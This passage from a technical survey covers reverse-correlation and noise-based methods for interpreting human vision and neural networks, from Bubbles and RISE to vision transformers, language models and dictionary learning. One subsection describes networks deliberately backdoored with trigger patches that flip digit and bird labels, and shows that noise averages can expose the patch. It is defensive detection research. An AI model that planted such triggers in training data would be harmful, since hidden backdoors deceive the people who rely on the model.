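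Bonnar, Schyns and Gosselin (2001), in *Understanding Visual Categorization from the Use of Information*, used it to compare three tasks with the same 20 photographs, which showed ten people with neutral and happy expressions. Forty-five students first learned the faces. One group then had to name each person, another had to judge their sex, and the third had to say whether the face was expressive. The researchers split each photograph into bands of coarse to fine detail and cut separate holes in each band, adjusting the number of holes to keep answers about 75% correct. For each region they computed

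score = (correct trials with the region visible)/(all trials with the region visible)

People needed an average of 33 bubbles to identify a face, 20 to judge its sex and 15 to judge whether it was expressive. In the finest band, the useful regions were the eyes, mouth and chin for identity, the eye on the left of the picture for sex, and the mouth for expression.

Bonnar and colleagues describe this as an exhaustive search within "a specified image generation space", which consists of pieces of 20 photographs. A mask can only show or hide what is already in a picture, whereas Gosselin and Schyns's white noise could produce an S that was in none of the stimuli.

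### The dispute over masks

Murray and Gold (2004), in *Troubles with bubbles*, worked out what the method recovers from a linear observer. Suppose the observer has template **T** and must tell signal **X** from signal **Y**. When **X** appears behind a mask **W**, the weighted sum is Σ TᵢWᵢXᵢ. This is the same as applying a template with weights TᵢXᵢ to the mask itself, so sorting masks by response recovers **T** multiplied by **X**, pixel by pixel. The same holds for **Y**, with the opposite sign because the correct answer is the opposite one. For an unbiased observer, the expected result is

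E[bubbles image] = u + v · b ∗ b ∗ [**T** ∘ (**X** − **Y**)]

where u and v are constants, ∘ multiplies pixel by pixel, and b ∗ b ∗ means blurring twice with the shape of a bubble.

Wherever the two signals are identical, **X** − **Y** is zero and the template disappears from the bubbles image. Ahumada gave weight to a line that never moved, which a bubbles image would miss. Additive noise recovers the whole template, and one can calculate the bubbles image from the template but not the template from the bubbles image. Murray and Gold also suspect that Bubbles seems to need fewer trials only because of the blurring. If so, additive noise with its fine detail removed might need just as few.

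Their second objection is that masks can change how people do a task. Their test used four discs, each with a wedge cut out, at the corners of an imaginary square. If the wedges face inwards, people see faint edges between the discs where none exist. Small rotations of the discs make the square look fat or thin, and three students said which they saw. In another version, all the wedges faced the same way, so no square appeared. An earlier experiment with additive noise had found that people used only one disc in this version, and five further observers did the same. With Bubbles, all three students used two or three discs, presumably because they relied on whichever disc was visible. With the illusory square, additive noise had shown that people also used the empty space between the discs. A Bubbles image has to be blank there, because uncovering an empty area changes nothing.

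Gosselin and Schyns published a reply, which Murray and Gold (2004) answered point by point in *Reply to Gosselin and Schyns*. Gosselin and Schyns thought the linear model too limited to set standards for research on categorisation. They argued that with bubbles one pixel wide, an experimenter could divide the bubbles image by **X** − **Y** and recover the template wherever the signals differ. They also ran an experiment in which people identified faces in roughly the same way with bubbles as with additive noise. Finally, they noted that people often see objects partly hidden behind others.

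Murray and Gold responded that nobody had run an experiment with one-pixel bubbles, and that dividing by differences close to zero would greatly magnify the errors. One of the new face experiments used 400 to 700 tiny bubbles, whereas earlier work had used about 25 larger ones. With so many bubbles, some part of every large region is visible. Murray and Gold also argued that finding that people's strategies stay the same in one task can't refute the finding that they change in another.

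This last point seems right, though a single counterexample doesn't show how common the problem is. Later evidence on faces supports Bubbles. In *When less is more*, Royer, Blais and colleagues (2015) found that people who were better at processing whole faces needed fewer bubbles, with a correlation of −0.79, or −0.72 after controlling for general ability. The two tasks evidently draw on much the same skill. But people could still rely on different parts of a face when most of it is hidden, so the correlation doesn't show that Bubbles finds the regions they normally use.

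A possible remedy from Murray and Gold's first paper is to multiply each pixel by a random number with mean 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.1. The whole picture stays visible, and for a linear observer the result contains the same information as an ordinary bubbles image. This would also help with networks, because even though a network's weights don't change during an experiment, a unit that responds to any of several patterns will respond to whichever one a bubbles mask leaves visible.

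### Masks on networks

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, applied random masks to image classifiers. The user picks one photograph I and one class, and the importance of pixel λ is the average score f for that class over all masks M that leave the pixel visible:

S(λ) = E[f(I ∘ M) | M(λ) = 1]

When a network found a cow in a photograph of sheep, the map explaining that result highlighted a black sheep. The network recognised only the white sheep as sheep.

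If a mask keeps each pixel with probability p, the formula is equivalent to

S(λ) = E[f] + Cov(f, M(λ))/p

The first term is the same for every pixel, and the second is ordinary reverse correlation between the mask and the response. The usual estimate divides by the expected number of times a pixel was visible, so chance variation in the actual number also affects the map. With 4,000 masks and p = 0.5, this variation adds an error of about 1.6% of the average score. Subtracting the average score first, or dividing by the actual count as Bubbles does, removes most of this error.

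Petsiuk and colleagues made their masks by drawing small random grids, enlarging them smoothly and shifting them by a random amount. They avoided masking pixels independently because the number of possible masks would be enormous and because slight changes to pixels can alter a network's output a great deal. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that the enlarged masks contain values between 0 and 1, so the interpretation of S as an average over visible pixels is only approximate.

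Researchers still use the method. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses 4,000 masks on an 8-by-8 grid as a control for methods that depend on a network's internal structure. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), thousands of masks are typical, which takes a lot of computation because the network has to process each masked image separately.

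Masking also requires choosing what replaces the hidden pixels. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) explains that multiplying by a mask after the usual preprocessing implicitly replaces them with a constant image. The map therefore reflects a comparison between the photograph and that constant image, and a different replacement could change the map.

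For finding unnamed features, the main drawback of RISE is that a bright area on the map shows only where the evidence for a class is. A person still has to guess whether the area's colour, texture or shape matters. The user also chooses the class, although the activation of an unlabelled unit could replace the class score.

### Variation within an image generator

An image generator is a network that turns a list of numbers, here called a code, into a picture. Randomising the code instead of the pixels produces realistic pictures that differ in many ways at once.

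*A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* describes an experiment of this kind with StyleGAN2, a generator trained on photographs of faces. The researchers found codes for 2,484 photographs of neutral faces. They made each stimulus by averaging the codes of ten random faces and adding a little Gaussian noise. Participants sorted 300 such faces as trustworthy, untrustworthy or neither, or as masculine, feminine or neither. For each person, the researchers subtracted the average code of one category from the average code of the opposite category, and moved a neutral starting face along the resulting direction. Among the ten people they analysed, the codes of the most extreme faces correlated between people at about 0.83 for masculinity and 0.53 for trustworthiness, which fits other evidence that people disagree more about trustworthiness.

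The training images affect what such an experiment finds. The researchers used neutral faces because StyleGAN2 was trained on too many smiling ones, and in their tests, too many smiling stimuli exaggerated the smiles in the results. Even then, the most trustworthy faces had toothy smiles. The researchers think participants responded to neutral faces that slightly resembled smiling ones. But changing one number in a StyleGAN2 code often alters several visible attributes, so some of the smiling might have come from the generator. Correcting for the covariance of the codes wouldn't solve this, because the generator links the attributes when it turns a code into a picture.

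Realistic results can also be misleading. A noisy pixel average looks noisy, but a generator can turn even a direction based on random answers into a sharp, plausible face. This makes it especially useful to run a permutation test, which compares the results with pictures generated from shuffled responses.

The same approach works on networks if a suitable generator exists. *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers* (2024) requires one that is controllable and matches the classifier's subject matter, such as digits or indoor scenes. The user must also choose which of the generator's codes to vary. StyleGAN2's input code has 512 numbers. A later code has 9,088, and its dimensions correspond more closely to distinct visual attributes. *Linking in Style* (2024) feeds generated images to a classifier, records the activations near its output and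 uses linear regression to predict the images' codes from those activations. The user can then change a unit's activation and generate a corresponding picture without first deciding what the unit represents. Neither method can find a property that the classifier uses but the generator never varies, such as a faint scanning artefact.

A 3D face model is easier to control than a trained generator, but it varies only the features its designers included. Another option is to start with unstructured noise and use the responses to refine it. Maiello, Storrs and colleagues (2022), in *A genetic algorithm to uncover internal representations in biological and artificial brains*, crossbred noise samples in which people had detected a signal. They report that this converged faster than averaging, produced sharper images, and could separate competing representations. They suggest using the method on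 network units too. Because early responses determine the later stimuli, a pattern that is missed at the start may never reappear.

### Random features and free descriptions

In 2024, researchers at Yale University published an experiment that used an image classifier's features as noise and let people describe what they saw in their own words. The classifier was a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. It had been trained to be robust, meaning that small changes designed to fool it were less likely to work. The researchers chose a layer with 1,024 features, many of which respond to textures or parts of objects.

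Each stimulus started from a random value for every feature, drawn from the range that feature takes on photographs. An image was then adjusted over 1,500 steps until the network's activations came close to those values. The resulting images looked like dreamlike mixtures of textures and fragments with no clear object. One hundred people each saw 100 different images for five seconds apiece and typed one to three things they had seen in each. Their answers included 2,578 different words, most often "grass", "sky" and "tree".

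To link words to features, the researchers converted each word into 300 numbers using a word embedding, a table in which related words have similar numbers. They reduced the words to 127 dimensions and the visual features to 213, then used linear regression to estimate how strongly each visual dimension was associated with each word dimension. This let them calculate the features associated with any word in the table and synthesise an image from them. The method worked even for some words that nobody had typed, because their numbers were similar to those of words that people had typed.

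They tested 350 of these reconstructions on 50 new people, who chose between the correct label and a random wrong one for each image. People chose correctly 88% of the time for the 250 words that earlier participants had used most, and 74% of the time for 100 other common words that earlier participants had typed fewer than ten times. Guessing would give 50%, and accuracy was above chance for 270 of the 350 words individually. In a harder test, another 50 people made three guesses about each of 100 images without being given any options. The most common answer was exactly right for 37 of the images, compared with about one expected by chance. The best results were for "bird", "tree" and "people".

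Shuffling the responses produced images that people recognised less well, so the recognisable objects didn't come from the method alone. The embedding also doesn't seem to have distorted the most common concepts much. When the researchers removed every response containing a concept's name and estimated its features from the other words, the new features for the ten most-used words had an average correlation of 0.85 with the originals.

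The researchers report an average of 37 trials per recognisable concept, compared with 20,000 for the S. That average is 10,000 trials divided by the 270 concepts people recognised. All 10,000 trials contributed to every reconstruction, so 37 trials would not be enough to recover one concept on its own. The saving is still large, but it comes from sharing data between concepts and from using features that already resemble parts of objects.

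The researchers also ran the experiment on the network that had supplied the features, using its three most probable classes for each image as its answers. Its reconstructions often looked superficially like the human ones, but the concept was less clear or unrecognisable. To check whether random error explained the difference, the researchers split the data in half. The network's features correlated at 0.85 between halves and people's at 0.56, while the correlations between network and people were 0.49 and 0.46. If the underlying associations were identical, those last two correlations should have been about √(0.85 × 0.56) = 0.69, so random error doesn't explain the difference. Some of it may arise because people could type any word, while the network had to choose among 1,000 classes, some as specific as "otterhound".

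This design relies much less on a list of concepts than the S experiment did, because the words come from the participants. But a trained network determines what can vary. Averaging each feature over the image also discards its position, so the results don't show whether an eye was above or below a mouth. The answers are still words, so to look for an unnamed feature, an investigator would have to replace them with something like a unit's activation.

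### Inputs unlike the training data

A network that learned from photographs may process synthetic images, including noise, differently.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested this for feature visualisations, which are synthetic images that a computer adjusts until they strongly activate a chosen unit. They used the output units of Inception-V1, an image classifier, because each corresponds to a known class. A good visualisation of "cat" should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats. The researchers measured this on a scale where 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The visualisations scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, and their scores rose only in the last third.

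Geirhos and colleagues also built networks that deliberately sent photographs and visualisations along different routes. A small added classifier distinguished them with 99.5% accuracy and switched between two sets of units. One unit responded to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation showed a donut. The network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They recommend using visualisations to explore a network but not to confirm what it does.

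Their measurements cover one visualisation method in one network and don't show that random noise has the same problem. But white noise looks even less like a photograph, so the concern is reasonable. Masks also create unnatural inputs. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier might label an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background as a balloon. Images from a good generator are probably safer, though they still differ from photographs. The Yale stimuli kept each feature within its usual range but combined features at random, and the final reconstructions could go beyond that range.

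Before relying on noise, an investigator can run the same layer-by-layer comparison on it. A more direct test is to use the template to predict a unit's responses to photographs not used in the experiment. If the template predicts responses well for new noise but badly for photographs, it probably describes behaviour that matters little in normal use.

An investigator can also add weak noise to many different photographs, subtract the response to each clean photograph, and average as usual. Stein's identity then gives the average gradient near real images. The noise is still unstructured, but the result now depends on which photographs the investigator chose, as it did with the missing trucks.

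## What noise experiments have found in neural networks

Most published noise experiments on networks have used image classifiers. A large classifier can process a million small images in about two minutes on one graphics processor. Researchers can sometimes compare the resulting template with the network's weights.

### Digits from a million noise images

Ali Borji and Sikun Lin ran an early experiment of this kind in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST's handwritten digits until it classified 99.2% of test digits correctly. They then gave it a million white-noise images, grouped these by the digit the network assigned, and averaged each group. The network classified most of the noise as 8, but the averages for 0 to 7 were still easy to recognise. When Borji and Lin fed all ten averages back to the network, it classified each as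 the expected digit except the 8, which it classified as a 2.

To measure how much information the averages contained, the researchers used them as a classifier. They multiplied each test digit by each average, pixel by pixel, added up the results and chose the digit whose average gave the largest total. This was right for 25.8% of test digits, compared with 10% for guessing.

They repeated the exercise with logistic regression, a much simpler classifier that computes one weighted sum of the pixels for each digit, adds a constant and picks the largest. Here the true template for each digit is known, because it is the list of weights. The classifier itself was 92.46% accurate. Its noise averages didn't look like digits, yet they classified 47.6% of test digits correctly. The true weights, used in the same way, classified 83.8%. (The rest of the gap to 92.46% presumably comes from the constants,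 which this kind of matching leaves out.)

Judging the two sets of averages by eye would have favoured the worse classifier. Borji and Lin took the digit-like averages as a sign that convolutional networks may extract features as the human visual system does, but the logistic regression result is a reason for caution. Neighbouring pixels in handwriting are usually bright or dark together, so training determines the coarse pattern of the weights much better than the differences between neighbouring weights. A correct template can therefore look like static. A convolutional network pools neighbouring pixels, which may be enough to make its averages smoother and easier to read.

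The 25.8% also doesn't measure how well the averages describe the convolutional network. They might predict its answers to fresh noise well and still fail on real digits. Borji and Lin's test of adding the averages to images suggests something like this. When they mixed 80% average with 20% noise, the network gave the intended digit 66.6% of the time, but this fell to 21.4% when they used a real digit instead of noise. Some of the drop is because a clear digit is strong evidence for its own class, but adding the mean training image of the intended digit in the same proportion worked 99.4% of the time.

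### Why the averages differ from the weights

Logistic regression computes only weighted sums, but a million trials didn't recover its weights because it assigns each image to the class with the highest score. The average of the images assigned to a class therefore depends on the other classes' weights too. Chance error is an unlikely explanation. By the sample-size formula, even if only 0.1% of the images were assigned to a digit, their average would have a cosine of about 0.97 with its expected value.

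Let **w**ₖ be the weights for class k, pₖ the fraction of noise images it wins, and σ² the variance of the noise, which has mean zero. Stein's identity gives

E[**n** | k wins] = (σ²/pₖ) Σⱼ aₖⱼ (**w**ₖ − **w**ⱼ)

where the sum covers all the other classes, and aₖⱼ measures how often the noise brings classes k and j close to a tie for first place. The average is thus a blend of differences between the weights of class k and those of its closest rivals.

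With two classes, the only difference is **w**₁ − **w**₂. If the weights are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), the average for the first class is proportional to (0, 1, −1), and pixel 1 disappears even though its weight is 1 for both classes. No experiment that records only decisions could recover that weight, because adding the same pattern to every class's weights never changes which class is chosen. If all ten digits were equally common and tied equally often, the averages would be the weights minus a shared pattern, so they would classify as well as the weights do.

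Noise rarely divides so evenly among the classes. Suppose class A scores 3 × pixel 1 − 6, class B scores pixel 2 − 2, and class C always scores 0. In white noise with a standard deviation of one, A and B each win about 2% of the time, when their pixel exceeds 2, and C wins the rest. The noise images that A wins average about (2.4, 0), and those that B wins average about (0, 2.4). A's weight is three times as large as B's, but the averages are equally long because the length of an average depends mainly on how rarely the class wins. For an image with pixel values (4, 5), the true scores are 6 for A and 3 for B, but matching the image against the averages favours B.

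Using each class's real-valued score as the response avoids the problem, because in logistic regression that score depends only on the class's own weights.

Borji and Lin recorded the activations of individual units inside their networks in response to a million random patterns. In the first layer, the spike-triggered averages matched the trained weights, as theory predicts for units that take one weighted sum of the pixels. The averages can't be checked this way in deeper layers. Some units in the network for colour photographs never responded to noise, so Borji and Lin replaced the rule that sets negative totals to zero with a smoother one, which means the templates they obtained describe the altered network.

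### Photographs and classes that no noise reaches

On CIFAR-10's colour photographs, the white-noise averages didn't resemble their classes. They classified 23.71% of test pictures correctly, compared with 28.69% for the mean training image of each class. Borji and Lin suggest that the objects in these pictures are less well aligned than MNIST's digits, so there may be no single pixel pattern to find.

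They also tried more structured noise. They described every training image as a sum of Gabor wavelets (small striped patches), found the main ways these sums varied, and combined those at random to make the noise. Averages from this noise correctly classified 35.5% of MNIST digits, up from 25.8%, but only 21.67% of CIFAR-10 pictures, slightly fewer than before. With noise from a generator briefly trained on digits, about 100 images were enough to produce averages that looked like digits.

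That last figure is less impressive than it sounds. If the noise already contains faint digits, the images that any competent classifier calls "3" will tend to contain faint 3s. Their average will look like a 3 whatever template the classifier uses, because most of the resemblance comes from the generator. This matters little when the aim is to picture a familiar class, but it could easily mislead someone looking for an unnamed feature.

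The largest test used networks trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Borji and Lin gave each network a million Gabor-noise images built from CIFAR-10's statistics. ResNet-152, the most successful, put no noise images into 564 of the classes. When the averages of the noise images in each class were used to classify 50,000 photographs, they got 0.18% right, which is 90 photographs, compared with about 50 for guessing. Other networks distributed the noise images far more unevenly, and two put all million into one class. The noise images were only 32 pixels wide, while the networks had learned from images 224 pixels wide, so the results may be weak evidence of how these networks treat ordinary noise.

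More trials would help slowly at best, because the network so rarely outputs the missing classes. The split can be very uneven even with ten classes. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, a network classified 484,047 of a million Gabor images as "bag" and three as "sandal".

### Finding a planted patch

The most encouraging result for a search without a concept list came from networks that Borji and Lin had deliberately corrupted. They placed a small x in the top-left corner of half the zeros in the training set and relabelled those images as 1. The trained network classified clean digits almost perfectly, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the corruption, but it labelled every zero with the x as a 1. They added a second patch to eights in another network's training set, and a third to half the birds in CIFAR-10, relabelling those patched birds as cats.

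In all three cases, the noise averages showed a strong mark where the patch had been. The analysis did not specify a patch, a corner or a shape. The veterinary logos that Bae and colleagues planted might well have shown up the same way. For MNIST, Borji and Lin also averaged the gradient of the network's error over the training images and found a much fainter mark.

The patches were nearly ideal targets because each always had the same pixels in the same place. Averaging would blur a patch that could appear anywhere. Borji and Lin also knew where to look, and an investigator who didn't would need a way to tell a suspicious mark from the rest of the template.

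### Noise in the shape and texture of faces

Averaging pixels works poorly when faces vary in pose, expression and lighting. In *Deeper Interpretability of Deep Networks*, Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2018) instead randomised the settings of a 3D face model. They rendered 26 million images of 2,000 invented people, varying their age, expression, viewpoint and lighting. A ten-layer network learned to identify the people from 15.75 million of these images and was right on more than 99.9% of the rest.

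In the face model, one list of numbers defines a face's shape and another defines its texture, the colouring of the skin. Xu and colleagues added Gaussian noise to one list at a time, making 10,000 variants of each kind for two of the people. The network still identified every face with altered shape. Texture noise roughly halved its accuracy, although to human eyes the shape noise, rather than the texture noise, seemed to change who the person was. Shape noise five times as strong as the differences that defined each person made many faces grotesque, but the network still gave the original name to 97% of the distorted faces for one person and 94% for the other.

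Every invented person had a distinctive shape and a distinctive texture, so the network could learn to rely on either. Its preference for texture may therefore be partly due to how the researchers built the training set.

To find which parts of the face mattered, Xu and colleagues measured the mutual information between each point on the face and the network's score for that person:

MI(S; R) = H(S) + H(R) − H(S, R)

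S is the position of a point on the face's surface, or the colour of a pixel in its texture. R is the score, and H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a variable is. If knowing S makes R easier to predict, the joint entropy H(S, R) is smaller than H(S) + H(R), and the mutual information is positive.

Estimating entropy directly takes a lot of data, so the researchers first replaced each value with the value of the same rank in a Gaussian distribution. If two scalar variables have a correlation of r after this step, their estimated mutual information is −½ log₂(1 − r²) bits, or about 0.2 bits when r is 0.5. This estimate is a lower bound on the true mutual information. Like averaging, it would miss the cheek's effect if moving it in or out raised the score equally. Mutual information also has no sign, so the map shows that the jaw matters but not whether a wider jaw raises the score.

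For the first person, the score depended on the shape of the jaw line, mouth and forehead and on the texture around the mouth. For the second, it depended on the shape of the cheeks and the texture of the forehead. These regions were the same from all five viewpoints. Shape noise affected the score but never changed the decision, because a score can fall a long way and still be the highest of 2,000. Xu and colleagues would therefore have had no variation to analyse if they had recorded only the network's decisions.

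They then applied the method to the layer just below the output. They reduced its activations to six principal components (the directions along which the activations varied most), which covered 26% to 30% of the variance. The components carried information about many parts of the face. To find which of these also mattered for the score, they computed

Red(S; L; R) = MI(S; L) + MI(S; R) − MI(S; R, L)

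where L is the component's activation. If L and R carry the same information about a point on the face, the first two terms count it twice and the third counts it once, so the difference is the shared part. Only some of what the components carried was shared with the score. For the first person, most of the shared information was in the second component for shape and the first for texture.

This partly separates readable information from information the network uses, but the evidence is still correlational. The layer and the output could both vary with the jaw even if the output relied on some other component, and the six components omit at least 70% of the variance. Changing a component and measuring the effect on the score would give stronger evidence.

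The noise could vary only the features in the face model, which its designers had derived from 872 scanned faces. Within those limits, the investigators didn't need to guess that the network would favour the jaw or the forehead.

### Giving networks and people the same noise

The faces experiment compared a network with earlier findings about people. Neri (2022), in *Deep networks may capture biological behavior for shallow, but not deep, empirical characterizations*, instead gave people and networks the same task, detecting or telling apart simple bars at different levels of contrast, and analysed their responses in the same way.

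Neri found that some combinations of architecture and training reproduced human trends in simple measures, such as the percentage of correct answers. More detailed measures, which describe how the underlying mechanism responds to the stimulus, showed large differences between the networks and people. The networks were able to learn these detailed properties, but the usual training hadn't led them to do so. Neri showed this by training networks to copy a circuit that he had designed to stand in for a human observer and fed with unstructured noise.

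Noise affects people and standard networks differently. Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021), in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, found that standard networks are unusually vulnerable to white noise when they classify objects, but less so to noise in which nearby pixels vary together. Networks trained on noisy images resembled people more closely, and could even predict how much noise a person could tolerate in a particular image. At the same level of white noise, a person may therefore see the object fairly well while a standard network is close to guessing. It would be fairer to compare them at noise levels where they are equally accurate.

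### Fixed patterns in vision transformers

Researchers can also study the activations that noise produces instead of averaging the inputs. In *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied three generations of DINO, an image network that learns without labels. Each generation is a transformer that divides an image into small square patches and computes a list of activations for each patch. Neighbouring patches of white noise have nothing in common, so any smooth pattern in the activations across patches must come from the network.

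Lin and colleagues gave each network one noise image and found the directions along which the patches' activations varied most. They kept the leading directions while neighbouring patches had clearly more similar values than chance would produce. This gave 62 directions for the mid-sized version of DINOv2 and 13 for DINOv3. These directions accounted for 53% and 65% of the variance in activations on ordinary photographs, respectively.

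Shrinking the directions that Lin and colleagues found in noise made newer DINO networks better at object discovery, a task in which a program groups patches with similar activations and draws a box around the object. The newer networks are much worse at this than older ones, although they do better on many other tasks. Shrinking the directions raised the share of photographs with a correctly placed box from 47.7% to 65.4% for DINOv2 and from 42.5% to 68.1% for DINOv3. Shrinking the same number of random directions didn't help. Lin and colleagues also traced the patterns to a training objective that makes the network predict the content of hidden patches. Networks trained with this objective kept the patterns in their last layer, while otherwise identical networks trained without it largely lost them.

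Nobody had to name the directions in advance, and changing them had a large effect. They describe the network's output rather than the input that drives it, so they aren't templates in the sense of reverse correlation. In DINOv3's last layer, about 95% of the response energy was the same for every noise image. Averaging the inputs could not have revealed this constant part of the response, because it doesn't correlate with the noise.

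The noise may not have been essential. A plain grey image worked as well for DINOv2, though less well for DINOv3. The researchers also had to choose to look for spatial smoothness, so they would have missed a fixed pattern that wasn't smooth.

### Where to put noise in a language model

An experimenter can brighten a pixel slightly or average two images to get another image, but can't change a word by a small amount or average "cat" and "although" to get another word. Changing one word can also alter a sentence's grammar, topic and tone at once, and a string of random words resembles ordinary text even less than white noise resembles a photograph.

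The simplest solution is to randomise the words in fixed slots. If f is the model's response, such as the activation of a unit or the log-odds of a particular next word, the effect of word w in slot i is

effect(w, i) = E[f | w is in slot i] − E[f]

This method is a direct counterpart of averaging noise by response, and it works on a model that is available only through an interface. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and often have vocabularies of 50,000 or more. With 50,000 tokens, ten slots would require estimating 500,000 effects, one for each token in each slot.

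A second option is to add Gaussian noise to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model converts its tokens into. This noise is continuous and Stein's identity applies, but the result is hard to interpret because most points between embeddings correspond to no text. A third option is to add noise to the activations of a later layer. This estimates which direction in that layer affects the output, but doesn't show which texts activate that direction.

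| Where the noise goes | Numbers to estimate | Trials for a cosine of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Any of 50,000 tokens in each of ten slots | 500,000 | 2.1 million |
| Any of 20 chosen words in each of ten slots | 190 | 810 |
| Embeddings of ten tokens, 4,096 numbers each | 40,960 | 175,000 |
| Activations at one position in one layer | 4,096 | 17,500 |

The trial counts assume simple averaging and a real-valued response to which every varied number contributes independently. Independence is a poor assumption for language. Suppose one slot contains "very" or "not", the next contains "good" or "bad", and a unit responds to praise. The unit is active for "very good" and "not bad" but inactive for "very bad" and "not good". Each word appears in one active phrase and one inactive phrase, so its average effect is zero, much like the blank classification image of a squared unit. Estimating the effects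 of word pairs would reveal the pattern, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion ordered pairs.

Short lists of words are practical to test, but somebody has to choose the words, which brings back much of the problem with concept lists. An investigator with access to the weights can also average gradients for embeddings and activations, which usually takes much less computation.

*Learning visual biases from human imagination* used random noise in an image network's activations, but the responses came from people. Researchers drew 150,000 random points in the space of those activations, turned them into pictures and asked online workers whether they saw a particular object. An average computed from the responses for "television" could pick out real televisions with an average precision of 23.8%, where chance was 2.6%. Workers weren't asked about colour, but for sports balls the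 average from Indian workers was red, like a cricket ball, and the average from Americans was brown or orange.

As of December 2026, no published experiment seems to apply reverse correlation directly to a language model or a vision-language model, by randomising its inputs and averaging them according to its responses. One may exist under another name. *Evidence for systematic semantic structure in individual letters* (2026) uses a closely related method. It measures how replacing one letter in an invented word changes a language model's judgment of the word's meaning, on dimensions such as temperature. In one study, the researchers placed 220 letter contrasts in randomly drawn carrier words and also asked people to judge them. Most people agreed with the model on 378 of 440 items. The random carriers serve as noise, because they average out the effect of the other letters. However, the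 researchers still chose the dimensions of meaning.

### Dimensions from similarity judgments

Researchers can also ask a language model to compare things without telling it which features to compare. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave models three objects at a time and asked which was the odd one out. The 1,854 objects included an alpaca, a satellite and an almond. ChatGPT-3.5 received written descriptions, and Gemini Pro Vision received pictures. Each model judged 4.7 million triplets, about 0.44% of those possible.

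The analysis gives each object i a list of numbers **x**ᵢ, none of them negative and most of them close to zero. The similarity of two objects is the product **x**ᵢ·**x**ⱼ, and the probability that object k is the odd one out is

exp(**x**ᵢ·**x**ⱼ) / [exp(**x**ᵢ·**x**ⱼ) + exp(**x**ᵢ·**x**ₖ) + exp(**x**ⱼ·**x**ₖ)]

A computer starts with lists of random numbers and adjusts them until they predict the judgments well. Each position in the lists is a dimension, which people name afterwards by looking at the objects with the highest values. Some dimensions resembled categories, such as animals or food, and others resembled visual properties, such as "many small things".

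For each model, Du and colleagues chose to keep the 66 most reproducible dimensions from repeated runs, so that they could be compared more easily with the 66 found in an earlier study of human judgments. The dimensions predicted 56.7% of ChatGPT's new choices and 63.4% of Gemini's, where guessing would give 33.3%. The models didn't always give the same answer to the same triplet, so even a perfect description could have reached only about 65% and 74%.

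The method finds these dimensions without labels, so it depends less on concepts chosen in advance than a probe does. But every object in the set has a common English name, so the method could miss distinctions that the model uses but that don't separate these objects. The dimensions also summarise the model's answers when it is asked to compare objects, and they may not correspond to anything it computes when it writes an essay or a program.

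Other studies of similarity judgments have mostly tested whether models reproduce what researchers already know about people. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, recovered the colour wheel and the spiral of musical pitch from the judgments of GPT models. *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (2025) reports eight-dimensional solutions that match human dimensions such as lightness and shininess well, but the red-green contrast less well. The researchers aligned each model's solution with the human one before comparing them, which is a sensible way to measure agreement but would tend to hide a dimension that only the model has.

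### Tracing a change from one example

Rozner and Shain (2026), in *Perturbation*, disturb a language model's weights instead of its input. They train the model briefly on a single altered sentence and then measure how its behaviour changes on other sentences. They reason that if the model uses the same internal representation for two sentences, training it on an altered version of one should also change its behaviour on the other.

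For example, they train a model to prefer the invented word "glam" to "duck" in "A duck quacks". This takes between one and five small updates to the weights. They then take another sentence containing "duck" and compute

log { [p̃(glam)/p(glam)] × [p(duck)/p̃(duck)] }

where p is the word's probability in that sentence before training and p̃ is its probability afterwards. A positive value means that the replacement has spread. If it spreads to other sentences about the bird but not to sentences about ducking under a branch, the model distinguishes the two senses.

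In one experiment, Rozner and Shain removed the ending "-er" from words in 98 sentences. The ending turns a verb into a noun in some words, such as "teacher", and makes a comparison in others, such as "taller". In the trained model RoBERTa-large, the change spread within each group by an average of 1.73, which multiplies the odds by about 5.6, and hardly at all between groups (0.003). In a model with random weights, it spread about as much between groups as within them, and only where words shared a token. Rozner and Shain emphasise this control because some methods trained to find a chosen concept also find it in untrained models.

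They also tested 20 nouns with several meanings. The score was the chance that two sentences using a noun in the same sense affected each other more than two using it in different senses, so guessing would score 0.5. Trained models scored between 0.69 and 0.87, and untrained ones between 0.50 and 0.56. A simple comparison of activations did about as well if the researchers could pick the best layer, but that comparison doesn't show that the similarity affects anything.

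The authors call the method unsupervised because the training sentence has no label, but people still choose the sentences, the replacement and the groups to compare. Researchers could avoid choosing the groups by measuring the spread between every pair of sentences in a large collection and letting an algorithm find clusters, which might include some that nobody had a name for. With 10,000 sentences, this would take 10,000 training runs and 100 million measurements. A cluster would show that the model handles some sentences alike, but not how it encodes what they share or how to change it.

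## Learning a dictionary of features from activations

Dictionary learning looks for a set of directions in a model's activations and approximates each activation by adding up a few of them. The directions form a long list of candidate features to search.

### Why single units are poor parts

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda write in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that each unit in a layer tends to respond to many concepts, and that features people can interpret typically combine a very large number of units. This makes it hard to interpret a layer by inspecting its units one at a time, although that would be simpler.

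The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a model represents more features than it has units. For example, a layer with two units might represent three features of a text by giving each its own direction:

| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| French | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Question | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Computer code | −1 | 0 |

Unit 1 goes up for French and for questions and down for code, so no single concept describes it.

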